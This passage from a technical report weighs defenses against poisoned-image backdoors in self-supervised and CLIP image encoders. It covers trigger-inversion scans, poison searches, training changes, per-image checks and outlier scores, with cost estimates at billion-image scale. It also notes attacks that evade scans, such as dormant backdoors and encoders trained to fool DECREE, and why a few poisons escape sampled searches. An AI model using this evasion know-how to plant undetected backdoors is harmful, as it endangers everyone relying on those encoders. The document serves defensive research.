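where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $d_{\text{out}}$ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart. SSL-Cleanse plots the average score against $K$ and picks the point where the curve bends most. On ImageNet-100, noise in the curve put this point at 20 clusters. Averaging each score with its neighbors moved it to 100, the true number of categories.

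For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse then optimizes two triggers that make images from other clusters resemble the ones in this cluster. It keeps one trigger small in area, to find patches, and the other low in total strength, to find faint patterns like CTRL's. An encoder counts as backdoored if any cluster's trigger is unusually small compared with the others. For a trigger of size $s$, the test is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{median absolute deviation}}>2,$$

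which roughly means two standard deviations from the median.

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean encoders and 600 that had been backdoored with poisoned images. All were small networks called ResNet-18. SSL-Cleanse classified 81.3% of them correctly. On ImageNet-100, it detected 72% of the backdoors from the colored-square attack and 87% of those from CTRL, but it also flagged 7 or 8 of every 50 clean encoders.

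An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. If one encoder in 100 had one and SSL-Cleanse performed as it did on ImageNet-100, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

$K$ is harder to choose for web images, which have no single correct number of categories. On ImageNet-100, using 20 clusters instead of 100 cut accuracy from 80% to about 50%. The 25,000 clusters at the coarsest level of DINOv3's curation would probably separate Rottweilers from most other subjects. But a target with only a few hundred pictures would share its cluster with many other subjects.

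The scan time also grows with $K$. If each trigger takes as long as a DECREE scan of a ViT-B, two triggers take 72 seconds per cluster.

| Number of clusters | A100-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as on ImageNet-100 | 2 | $4 |
| 25,000, as at DINOv3's coarsest level | 500 | $1,000 |
| 7.9 million, with 127 images each | 158,000 | $316,000 |

SSL-Cleanse took about 20 minutes on two RTX 3090 GPUs for a ResNet-18 and 100 clusters. A ViT-B needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic per image, so the same scan would take about seven hours on one RTX 3090, which is broadly consistent with two hours on a faster A100. The scan time still doesn't depend directly on the number of training images, but a more varied dataset needs more clusters.

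More clusters also produce more false alarms. On ImageNet-100, about 15% of clean encoders had at least one suspicious cluster among 100. If every cluster has the same independent chance of a false alarm, a clean encoder would have about 40 suspicious clusters among 25,000, so the method would flag almost every encoder. With a stricter threshold, SSL-Cleanse would avoid this but miss more of the weak backdoors it is meant to find.

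### Results from 2025 and 2026

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade these scans. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes one intended to make an encoder look clean to DECREE.

Jin and colleagues tested scans on encoders with a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. DECREE flagged none of five backdoored ResNet-50 encoders before fine-tuning, none of five afterwards, and none of ten clean ones. Because it flagged nothing in 20 scans, the test can't show whether their version of DECREE would have caught an ordinary backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models but did not list the true target among its five most suspicious classes.

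This attack requires control over the encoder's weights, so it threatens people who download encoders more than developers who train their own on web images. Feng and colleagues had earlier trained a backdoored encoder to evade DECREE's scan. The mask grew to 14% of the maximum, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%.

CLIP-Inspector did much better in Jin and colleagues' test, flagging all five backdoored CLIP models. They didn't run it on any clean CLIP models, so the test doesn't measure its false positive rate.

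Jindal and colleagues did test clean models, training 10 of them and 40 backdoored ones by adding a small trainable network to CLIP. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 38 of the backdoored models and 9 of the clean ones. It searches for a faint pattern across the whole image, limiting how much each pixel can change rather than how many pixels change. This let it detect several kinds of trigger, including invisible ones. In most of these tests, the backdoor was in the added network, not the encoder, but the method also worked in a smaller test on backdoored image encoders.

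CLIP-Inspector needs a list of candidate targets, and in the main tests the list of 50 always included the correct one. CLIP can turn any class name into a target for the scan. An encoder trained on images alone can't do this, so a defender would have to use clusters again.

A negative scan result is weak evidence that the training images are free of poisons. DECREE can miss the best-known attack that uses only images, and SSL-Cleanse missed more than a quarter of the backdoors from that attack on ImageNet-100. Neither has a published test on a ViT-B trained without captions, let alone one trained on a billion images.

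### From a recovered trigger back to the images

A scan of the finished encoder can detect a backdoor only after the developer has paid for training. The developer could scan unfinished versions during training, and 1,000 DECREE scans at 36 seconds each would take only ten hours. However, nobody appears to have tested how early a backdoor becomes detectable.

If the scan raises an alarm, a developer can try to repair the encoder by fine-tuning it, as Zheng and colleagues did, or screen its inputs with a detector such as those in *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) and *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). To remove the cause, the developer would have to find the poisoned images and train again, which may cost far more than the scan. The scan doesn't identify those images, but it produces a pattern that the developer can use to look for them.

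The closest test of this idea used labeled data. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, added faint patterns to some CIFAR-10 images and gave those images the label of the target class. Their method reconstructs the pattern from a classifier trained on this data and subtracts it from every image labeled as the target class. It then deletes any image that the classifier now assigns to a different class.

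In 36 tests, this method found 83% to 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0% to 21% of the clean images in the target class. After deletion and retraining, the attack succeeded on at most 4.9% of triggered images.

The test would probably fail on the poisons in Saha and colleagues' attack. Xiang and colleagues' poisons have the wrong label, so subtracting the pattern from a truck labeled "cat" reveals a truck. But removing the colored square from one of Saha and colleagues' Rottweiler images still leaves a Rottweiler, and the embedding may hardly change. Subtraction also can't restore pixels that a patch has replaced.

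A defender could instead use the recovered trigger to narrow the search. The defender would first embed all billion images with the backdoored encoder, which takes 65 A100-hours, then stamp the trigger on some ordinary images, embed those too, and select the training images with the closest embeddings. If the scan has found a trigger for Rottweilers, this selection should contain most of the Rottweilers, including the poisoned ones.

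With 300,000 clean Rottweilers and 1,000 poisons, about one in 300 selected images would be poisoned, close to the 0.5% at which researchers usually test detectors. Running PatchSearch's paste test on every selected image, with 1,000 test images each, would take about 20 A100-hours. The whole search would take about 85 A100-hours, compared with 4,100 for the paste test alone in a full PatchSearch of the collection. This estimate assumes that the selection contains most of the poisons. No one seems to have published a test of such a search on an encoder trained without labels.

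More simply, the defender could train a small classifier to search the images for the recovered pattern itself, as PatchSearch does with its top 20 patches. This works only if the recovered pattern resembles the real trigger. Xiang and colleagues reconstructed most of their patterns accurately, but DECREE's masks cover only part of the trigger.

Another option is to adapt Neural Cleanse, which finds the neurons that respond strongly to the recovered trigger and uses them to recognize test images containing the real one (*Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020). A defender could check the same neurons while embedding the training images. This might find poisoned images even if the recovered trigger looks different from the real one, as long as the encoder responds to both in the same way.

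Trigger inversion can also find a pattern that no attacker planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a case where a pattern recovered by Neural Cleanse worked almost perfectly for a class that had never been poisoned. Jindal and colleagues warn that methods for finding small triggers can return such patterns, which exploit ordinary weaknesses of the model. No training image would contain the pattern, so searching the images for it would return only false alarms. If a defender finds no repeated pattern among the flagged images, they can't tell whether the scan was wrong or the search missed the poisons.

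## Can a defender afford to train the encoder more than once?

A developer who uses PatchSearch or ASSET has to train at least twice, first a search model and then the final encoder. A developer who scans the finished encoder and finds a backdoor also needs another training run.

Two training runs may not be enough, because the poisons that a detector misses may still give the retrained encoder a backdoor. Chen and colleagues saw this when they tested DEFUSE, a detector described below, on a dataset with 1% poisons. DEFUSE removed 43.8% of the poisons, but after retraining the attack still succeeded on 49.1% of triggered images, only slightly below the 51.2% without any defense.

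A third run doesn't need a new search model, because the first model still has the backdoor and the defender can search with it again. If the first search recovered the trigger, the defender can also paste it on ordinary images to test early versions of the final encoder, and could then stop a failing run early.

### The price of one run

The table gives the reported training time for five encoders. The last column converts that time into embedding passes over the reference case, at 65 A100-hours per pass. The conversion treats an H100 as three A100s, roughly the ratio of their peak speeds.

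| Encoder | Reported GPU-hours | Passes over the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 300 epochs on ImageNet | 52 (H100) | 2.4 |
| CAPI, ViT-L | 5,763 (A100) | 89 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 22,016 (A100) | 340 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 61,440 (H100) | 2,800 |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-G, trained with captions | 368,640 (A100) | 5,700 |

The first figure comes from *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) and the second from *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025). Siméoni and colleagues list the other three.

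A second DINOv2 run would cost $44,000 at $2 per A100-hour. A second DINOv3 run would take ten days on 256 GPUs and cost about $184,000 at an assumed $3 per H100-hour. These are large sums for a university group, but small compared with what the developers had already spent. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole DINOv3 project used 9 million GPU-hours, so the final run was about 0.7% of the total. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a project total of around 200,000 GPU-days, of which one run was about 0.5%.

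No image-only encoder larger than DINOv3 seems to have appeared in 2026, and some recent ones were trained on less data. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) describes JEM, which has 7 billion parameters, the same as DINOv3. JEM beat DINOv3 on one segmentation task after training on a twelfth of the data. Fu and colleagues trained their 1.1-billion-parameter encoder on less than a third as many samples as DINOv3.

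The search model can be much smaller than the final encoder. For a ViT-B, the earlier estimate of 195 A100-hours per training pass assumed that the network processes each image once, but current methods use many crops. For each image, JEM's student processes two crops of 256×256 pixels and eight of 112×112, and its teacher processes two more large ones. With 16×16-pixel patches, a large crop has 256 patches, a small one 49, and an ordinary 224×224 image 196. Training the student takes about three times the arithmetic of a forward run, so each image costs

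$$\frac{3\,(2\times256+8\times49)+2\times256}{196}\approx16$$

embedding runs. This ignores any work saved on masked patches. A training pass over a billion images would then take about 1,100 A100-hours. Scaling DINOv3's reported hours down to the size of a ViT-B gives about 600.

Training a ViT-B search model for about 2.4 passes over the dataset, as DINOv3 did, would take roughly 1,400 to 2,600 A100-hours, or $2,800 to $5,200. That is less than the 4,100 A100-hours that PatchSearch's original paste test would take.

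A developer may not need a separate run, because large projects train many trial models on their own data before the final one, and some of these could probably also serve as search models.

### Stopping the search model early

A search model only has to learn the backdoor, so it may not need a full training run. Tejankar and colleagues trained a small BYOL encoder on poisoned ImageNet-100 for 200 epochs (passes over the training images) and saved it every 20 epochs. The table shows how many of the 4,950 triggered test images a classifier assigned to the target category at some of these checkpoints.

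| Epoch | Target: Rottweiler | Target: ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73 | 68 |
| 40 | 392 | 66 |
| 60 | 3,145 | 285 |
| 80 | 1,787 | 262 |
| 100 | 2,690 | 1,042 |
| 200 | 1,927 | 896 |

The Rottweiler backdoor was stronger at epoch 60 than at the end of training. The ambulance backdoor was weak at epoch 80 and reached its final strength around epoch 100. A defender who stopped at epoch 60 would avoid 70% of the training but might miss the ambulance attack, while one who stopped at epoch 100 would avoid half and probably catch both. Tejankar and colleagues measured only the strength of the backdoors at these epochs and didn't report running PatchSearch on the partly trained encoders.

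They suggest training until the attack is about as effective as it would be on a fully trained model. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that, but could track accuracy on ordinary images instead. That accuracy had reached about 61% by epoch 100 for both targets, compared with a final 67%. At epoch 60, however, it was 53% for both, and only one target had a strong backdoor.

An epoch on ImageNet-100 also has no clear equivalent on a billion images. By epoch 60, the small encoder had processed poisons about 39,000 times. If a billion images contain 1,000 poisons and training draws each image 2.4 times, the search model processes poisons only 2,400 times in the whole run. The small encoder reached that number before epoch 4 and still showed almost no backdoor at epoch 20.

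The comparison is rough because the small encoder was still poor at recognizing anything at epoch 20. A model that has trained on hundreds of millions of images may learn a new pattern from far fewer examples. But if learning depends on how many times the model sees the pattern, a search model that stops halfway through a run this short could miss a backdoor that the final encoder goes on to learn.

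### Using a smaller or different search model

PatchSearch produces a list of images to delete, and a defender can train any encoder on the rest. Tejankar and colleagues did this for the small MoCo v2 encoder, on which PatchSearch had failed. Only 52.5% of the top 20 patches it found with that encoder came from poisoned images, compared with 96.5% with the ViT-B. After they removed the images flagged using the ViT-B and retrained the small encoder, it misassigned 37 images instead of 703, close to the 35 misassigned by an encoder trained without poisons.

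In this test, a larger model cleaned the data for a smaller one, but the developer of a 7-billion-parameter encoder would want the opposite. The same small architecture, a ResNet-18, worked very well as a search model when trained with BYOL, so size doesn't explain the result. Of the BYOL version's top 20 patches, 99.5% came from poisons. The attack also succeeded far more often on that version, at 42.0% compared with 14.2%. The search apparently depends on how readily the search model learns the backdoor, so a defender should choose one that is easy to attack.

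The BYOL version also worked when the target category was missing from the rest of the data. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 pictures of a single dish, all with the trigger, to ImageNet-100, and repeated this for four dishes. The attack succeeded on about 62% of triggered food pictures, and PatchSearch found 99.7% of the poisoned pictures.

Training a small search model would cost little, even on a billion images. The ViT-S in the table above took 78 seconds per epoch on eight H100s for ImageNet's 1.28 million images. At that speed, one pass over a billion images would take about 135 H100-hours. The full 2.4 passes would take about 325 H100-hours, which is about half a percent of DINOv3's training time and would cost roughly $1,000.

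A large encoder might learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned images than a small one needs. The failed search with MoCo v2 gives some reason to worry about this. As a precaution, a defender could train two or three small models with different methods, which would take little compute. Nobody seems to have tested whether a small search model can clean the data for an encoder a hundred times its size.

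### Training on a sample

A search model could train on a random 1% of the reference case, or 10 million images, for a hundredth of the price. On average, the sample would have the same share of poisoned images as the full dataset, but only a hundredth as many of them.

| Poisons in a billion images | Expected in a 1% sample | Expected in a 30% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50,000 | 1.5 million |
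| 100,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| 250 | 2 or 3 | 75 |

If attacks need a fixed share of the data, a 1% sample is excellent for the search, since at a poisoning rate of 0.5% it would still contain 50,000 poisons. But if attacks need a fixed number of poisons, the sample is nearly useless against an attack with 1,000. It would contain about ten, which are unlikely to give the search model a backdoor; in Saha and colleagues' test on ImageNet-100, even about 60 had almost no effect. To keep 300 of the 1,000 poisons, the defender would have to train on 30% of the collection, and 300 would be barely enough to give the search model a backdoor.

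Dividing the collection by subject should work better than sampling it at random, though this is untested. The defender could use embeddings from an existing encoder to sort the billion images into 100 groups of 10 million and train a separate small model on each. Together, the models would process as many images as one model trained on everything, so this saves no computation. But if the poisons are all pictures of Rottweilers, most of them should land in one group, where they would make up 0.01% of the images instead of 0.0001%. That group's model would also learn mostly how dogs differ, which may make a colored square stand out more.

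Curation is a more certain way to reduce training compute. A search model only needs to train on the images kept after curation, because the final encoder won't use the others.

### Recording losses during the only run

Training already computes a loss for every image. A detector called BaDLoss compares how each image's loss changes during training with how the loss changes for a few images known to be clean, and it flags images with unusual changes as possibly poisoned. Its tests used labeled datasets up to the size of ImageNet-1k.

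With labels, the loss measures how well the network predicts the category, which a trigger can make unusually easy. Without labels, the loss may only measure how well two crops of an image match, and many clean images, such as plain logos or repeating patterns, are also easy to match. Anti-backdoor learning, which also relies on losses, found only about 6% of the poisons with visible triggers in the ASSET comparison.

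A run like DINOv3's would produce about 8 gigabytes of losses at two bytes each, which is easy to store. But it would give only two or three losses per image, compared with 200 for a training run on ImageNet-100. Each loss also depends on the random crops, so a poisoned image may produce an ordinary loss because its trigger was outside the crop. Averaging 200 independent losses reduces this noise by a factor of 14, while averaging 2.4 reduces it by a factor of only 1.5. If the program draws images at random, about 9% of them never come up.

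A defender could get longer histories by saving the encoder at ten points during training and computing every image's loss with each saved version. With a ViT-B and two crops per image, this takes about 1,300 A100-hours, as much as training a search model. With a 7-billion-parameter encoder, it takes about 80 times as much compute, or more than half of what DINOv3's entire run used.

The defender could also average the losses within small clusters of similar images. A cluster of 127 images, each drawn 2.4 times on average, gives about 300 losses, enough to notice an unusual average. This works only if poisons make up much of the cluster, which requires an encoder that already groups them by trigger.

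Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag a poisoned image late, because the encoder has to train on an image before the image has a history to check. The program can then skip the image, but if each image is drawn only two or three times, much of the harm may already be done. To undo it, the developer would have to return to an earlier saved version of the encoder and repeat part of the run.

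### Making the trigger less useful in training

A defender can also change the training so that poisoned images do less harm, without having to find them. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop from one training image onto another and weights each image in the loss by the area it covers. If the crop covers 30% of the picture, matching the crop's source image counts for 30% of the loss and matching the other image counts for 70%.

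For a ViT-B trained with 0.5% poisons, i-CutMix reduced the number of misassigned images from 1,709 to 242 and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 70.6% to 75.6%. For a small BYOL encoder, it reduced the number from 2,080 to 365 and barely changed accuracy. An encoder trained on clean data misassigns about 15 to 25 images, so i-CutMix alone leaves part of the backdoor in place. Combining it with PatchSearch reduced the ViT-B's misassigned images to 19.

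Tejankar and colleagues also tested which part of i-CutMix helps, using Rottweilers as the target. The encoder misassigned 1,412 images without any pasting and 268 with i-CutMix. Pasting a black box instead of a real crop left 1,333 misassigned, and pasting a box of random noise left 1,480. The benefit therefore comes from adding part of another image, not from hiding part of the original. They think the pasted crops force the encoder to use the whole image instead of one small patch. In support of this, i-CutMix also made patches from clean images less able to move other images into their cluster.

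Oddly, removing the weighting from the loss lowered the errors further, to 104, but it also eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. A developer who cares more about preventing backdoors than about accuracy might prefer that version.

The method needs no extra training run, and it doesn't get harder when poisons are rare, because it doesn't involve detecting them. That makes it attractive for a billion-image dataset. But nobody seems to have tested it against this attack on a teacher–student encoder like DINOv3. These encoders already train on masked images, but masking is more like the black box than the pasted crop, so it may offer little protection. The explanation also gives no reason to expect i-CutMix to stop an invisible trigger that covers the whole image.

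Because i-CutMix weakens the backdoor, an encoder trained with it works poorly for finding poisoned images. Tejankar and colleagues turned it off for the search and on for the final training run, so a developer who wants both defenses needs a separate model for each step.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean labeled images leaves the work to whoever uses the encoder. With the ViT-B, 686 images were still misassigned after fine-tuning, so this defense protects much less well than i-CutMix. The user also has to store a separate encoder for every task, and each copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

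### Checking each image while the encoder is in use

Two methods from 2026 leave in place an encoder that may have a backdoor and check each submitted image for a trigger. Neither requires retraining, but both add computation to every image for as long as the encoder is in use.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, compare the suspect encoder with two trusted ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Large encoders tend to arrange images in similar ways even when different groups train them. If a truck carries a trigger, the suspect encoder may place it among the dogs, while the other two still place it among the trucks. A small network learns to notice the disagreement. It converts the three embeddings into vectors $h_s$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ of equal length and computes

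$$\text{agreement}=\alpha\cdot\frac{\cos(h_s,h_1)+\cos(h_s,h_2)}{2}+\beta,$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Training raises the score when all the embeddings come from the same image and lowers it when they come from different ones, so it needs no poisons. A second version of the network repairs the suspect embedding by moving it step by step toward what the other two encoders imply.

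They tested the method on a ViT-B with seven kinds of backdoor. Repairing the embeddings cut the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and didn't lower accuracy on ordinary images. Repair worked least well against Noisy Alignment, the attack that places a triggered object beside a picture of the target. That attack still succeeded 18% of the time, but training one network for both detection and repair lowered that rate to 4%.

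They also prove that, for an ideal network, the average gap in scores between matching and mismatched embeddings is at least as large as the information the encoders share. But they assume that a mismatched embedding comes from an unrelated image. A trigger that makes a husky look like a Rottweiler causes a smaller disagreement than one that makes a truck look like a dog.

The method needs two more encoder runs per image for detection. Repair with the default settings adds the equivalent of about four more, estimated from the number of weights in the network. Checking a billion submitted images with two ViT-B encoders would take about 130 A100-hours, or $260, which is little compared with the cost of running a 7-billion-parameter encoder on them.

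Chen and colleagues' DEFUSE instead fine-tunes an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding. If the embedding of a truck image containing the trigger resembles a dog's, the generator draws a dog. DINOv2 then embeds both the original image and the drawing, and DEFUSE flags the original if the two embeddings have a low cosine similarity. Comparing pixels works less well, because two pictures of the same dog can have very different pixels.

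On ImageNet, DEFUSE caught 85% of images with the colored-square trigger, with a precision of 81%. If half the test images had triggers, as the other detectors' results suggest, it wrongly flagged about 20% of the clean ones. Such errors could be more common on web images, because the drawings match least well for crowded scenes and pictures with text.

DEFUSE needs far more computation than the Platonic Defense. Its generator takes 20 steps per image, and each step needs perhaps 1.5 trillion operations at 512×512 pixels, so each image takes about 860 times as much computation as one ViT-B embedding. A billion images would take roughly 56,000 A100-hours, or $111,000, which is more than twice the cost of training DINOv2.

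Chen and colleagues also used DEFUSE to filter training images, and in that test, described earlier, it missed more than half of the poisons. This is probably because a poisoned image of a Rottweiler still shows a Rottweiler, so the embedding and the drawing agree. The Platonic Defense should have the same difficulty, since trusted encoders would also place that image among the dogs. When the researchers trained an additional classifier on the images DEFUSE had flagged and 10,000 clean ones, it found 99.8% of the poisons, and the attack success rate after retraining fell to 0.1%. The same kind of classifier raised PatchSearch's detection rate from 23.1% to 98.3%, so the classifier seems to account for most of the improvement.

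The tests of both methods also used much smaller training runs than a web-scale attack would involve. For DEFUSE, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and added backdoors to existing CLIP models. The tests of the Platonic Defense added backdoors to encoders that others had trained, by briefly training them further on poisoned images. These attacks almost always succeeded, while Saha and colleagues' attack on an encoder trained from scratch succeeded about a third of the time. A weaker backdoor probably moves an embedding less, which would make it harder to notice.

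The Platonic Defense also depends on encoders that don't share the backdoor. In a test with four trusted encoders, the attack never succeeded when none of them had the backdoor. It succeeded 26% of the time when SigLIP2 also had it, and 70% of the time when both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 did. A single set of poisoned images could cause this, because developers crawl many of the same websites and the images could end up in the training data of both the suspect encoder and the encoders meant to check it.

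## Can unusual neighborhoods in embedding space reveal poisons at web scale?

A defender may be able to find the poisons using only a search model's embeddings, without pasting patches on other images or training a second network. Huang and colleagues measure how far each image's embedding lies from its nearest neighbors and flag unusually isolated images. They developed the method for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. On their project page, they call the method "highly scalable" and say it can handle billions of images.

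They are right about the computation, because the method compares each image with only about 2,000 others. But this shortcut also affects which poisons the method can find, and the only comparable test without captions suggests nearly the opposite rule.

### Comparing an image with its neighbors

The simplest score is the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor, written $k\text{-dist}(q)$. Huang and colleagues use $k=16$. A large distance doesn't have to be suspicious, since some kinds of pictures vary more than others and all lie far apart. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares the distance with the same distance for each neighbor $o$:

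$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)},$$

where $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbors. The score is about 1 for an image that is no more isolated than its neighbors.

The dimension-aware variant, DAO, raises each ratio to a power:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}.$$

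LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. Doubling the radius of a circle makes its area 4 times as large, and doubling the radius of a ball makes its volume 8 times as large. In five dimensions the factor is 32, so an image whose neighbors are twice as far away lies in a region with a 32nd of the density. DAO thus turns a ratio of distances into an approximate ratio of densities. Huang and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances to the neighbors:

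$$\text{LID}(o)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in NN_k(o)}\ln\frac{\text{dist}(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose $k=3$ and an image's third-nearest neighbor is at a distance of 0.6, while each of its three neighbors has neighbors at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. All three ratios are $0.6/0.3=2$, so SLOF is 2. The formula gives each neighbor an LID of 5.1, so DAO is $2^{5.1}$, or about 34. If the image's third-nearest neighbor were at 0.36 instead, SLOF would be 1.2 and DAO about 2.5.

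DAO makes a difference when LID varies across a collection, as when it mixes scanned receipts, which vary in few ways, with street scenes, which vary in many. If LID were the same everywhere, DAO would change the scores but hardly affect their order.

### Tests on captioned web images

Huang and colleagues planted poisons in CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned web pictures. Many links had expired, so they could download only 2.3 million. Their lowest poison rate, 0.01%, comes to about 230 poisons. They trained CLIP models on the poisoned data, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder.

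The triggers included a pasted patch, a faint picture blended over the image, a photo filter, a striped pattern and a slight warping of the whole image. Two attacks used several triggers at once. PatchSearch can find only patches, while a neighborhood score doesn't depend on the trigger's shape.

The neighborhood scores were compared with older detectors such as Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output. Methods designed for labeled data often failed, while the local density scores separated poisons from clean images well. Checking all of CC3M took less than 15 minutes on four A100s, or about one GPU-hour.

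They measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poison scores higher than a randomly chosen clean image. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. At an AUC of 0.999, an average of 0.1% of clean images score higher than a given poison, which is a million images in a billion.

### A backdoor that nobody seems to have planted

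Huang and colleagues also ran DAO on CC3M without adding any poisons. Among the suspicious images, they found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the lowest poison rate in their tests. The researchers suspect the pictures act as an unintentional backdoor.

To check this, they used optimization to reconstruct a trigger from a CLIP model. Other people had trained the model on a larger relative of CC3M, with about 12 million pairs, and released it through OpenCLIP, an open-source project. They pasted the trigger on every image in ImageNet's validation set and used the model to classify the images, adding the cake caption to the usual 1,000 category names. The model matched 98.8% of the images to the cake caption.

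This shows that a released model has a usable weakness tied to that caption. It is weaker evidence that the 798 pictures caused the weakness, because trigger inversion can also find strong patterns for targets that nobody poisoned. Comparing the strength of this trigger with that of triggers reconstructed for captions that occur only once would help settle whether the pictures were the cause.

Many of the other images at the top of the list were placeholders that websites show in place of a missing picture, still paired with the original picture's caption. Deleting them does no harm and probably improves the dataset. But a billion-image crawl would contain far more of them, and a person looking for an attack would have to look through them first.

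### Why the method is so fast

Linear scaling from 2.3 million images gives

$$\frac{10^9}{2.3\times10^6}\times1\ \text{GPU-hour}\approx435\ \text{GPU-hours},$$

or $870 at the assumed price. Dividing by CC3M's nominal 3 million images would give about 330 hours, which is too low because the test didn't include them all. Neither figure includes training the CLIP model, which took Huang and colleagues about 100 GPU-hours.

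The search scales linearly with the size of the dataset because the number of comparisons per image stays fixed. Huang and colleagues draw random batches of 2,048 images and find each image's 16 nearest neighbors within its batch, counting caption embeddings as possible neighbors. They call a search of the whole dataset "prohibitively costly" and report that random batches describe a neighborhood well enough.

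For an encoder without captions, the comparisons would take

$$10^9\times2{,}047\times2\times768\approx3.1\times10^{15}\ \text{operations},$$

or about 21 seconds on the A100 of the reference case. Nearly all of the 435 hours must therefore go to loading and embedding the images. A developer who had already stored the embeddings could run the check for almost nothing.

### How poisons can be both clustered and isolated

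PatchSearch relies on poisons lying close together, which seems to contradict a method that looks for isolated images. Feng and colleagues also describe a "dense area" of the embedding space where a backdoored encoder places images with the trigger.

The batches explain most of the conflict. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poison shares its batch with an average of 0.2 others. Its 16 nearest neighbors in the batch are nearly all clean, so it looks isolated even if hundreds of other poisons lie beside it in the full dataset. Huang and colleagues describe the poisons as "tightly clustered" but far from clean data. The birthday cakes fit this explanation too. The dataset has 798 of them, but a batch that contains one has an average of only 0.7 others.

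A full search would therefore make the detector worse as well as slower. If 230 poisons form a tight group, a poison's 16 nearest neighbors could all be other poisons. Each would be about as far from its own neighbors as the first poison is from its neighbors, so SLOF would be close to 1.

The score weakens well before a batch contains 16 other poisons. At a rate of 0.5%, a poison has about ten in its batch. Suppose those ten are its nearest neighbors, with ratios of 1, and that the other six neighbors are clean images with ratios of 2. SLOF is then

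$$\frac{10\times1+6\times2}{16}\approx1.4,$$

compared with 2 if all the neighbors were clean. So this is a rare case of a detector that benefits from a low poison rate. The instructions for the program, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, recommend large batches but assume that the poison rate is low. If it isn't, they suggest comparing the images with a small clean set instead.

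### The opposite rule for encoders without captions

Captions probably affect how far poisons lie from clean images, which batches don't explain. With captions, the poisons can be pictures of anything. Training pulls the embeddings of a truck, a teapot and a beach toward the word "Rottweiler", although these images have little in common with real Rottweilers except the text. Without captions, the poisons show real Rottweilers, so their embeddings are likely to stay near those of other Rottweilers.

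Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested this on encoders trained without captions in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They used a sample with the same number of images from each category and the same number of poisons, and counted how many of the nearest neighbors of clean target-category images were poisons. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbors were poisons and roughly as many came from the target category itself, so poisons and clean target images were thoroughly mixed.

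The attack may depend on this mixing. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 57% of the time with a 5×5-pixel patch but only 0.1% of the time with a 10×10 patch. Li and colleagues think that a trigger that is too strong crowds out the rest of the image, so the encoder no longer connects it with the target category. If that's right, poisons that are very isolated from clean target images won't work, and an outlier score would be weakest on the poisons that do work.

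Yet the images with the trigger were also much closer to each other than the images of any ordinary category. Li and colleagues therefore delete the densest clusters, whereas Huang and colleagues delete the most isolated images. To find the clusters, Li and colleagues used DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms a cluster wherever a minimum number of images lie within a fixed distance of each other. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

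| Poison rate | Minimum number of images | Poisons found | Clean images flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The setting that flags few clean images leaves a working backdoor. In the second row, about 100 of the 500 poisons remain. In the last row, only about 55 of 2,500 remain, yet the attack succeeds more often, so the number of missed poisons doesn't fully explain the attack's success.

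Another clustering algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poisons at the 1% rate with no false alarms. It took 1.5 hours on 50,000 images, compared with about 10 seconds for DBSCAN.

No one seems to have tested Huang and colleagues' scores on an encoder trained only on images. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the scores would work less well on such an encoder than on CLIP.

### How many images to compare with

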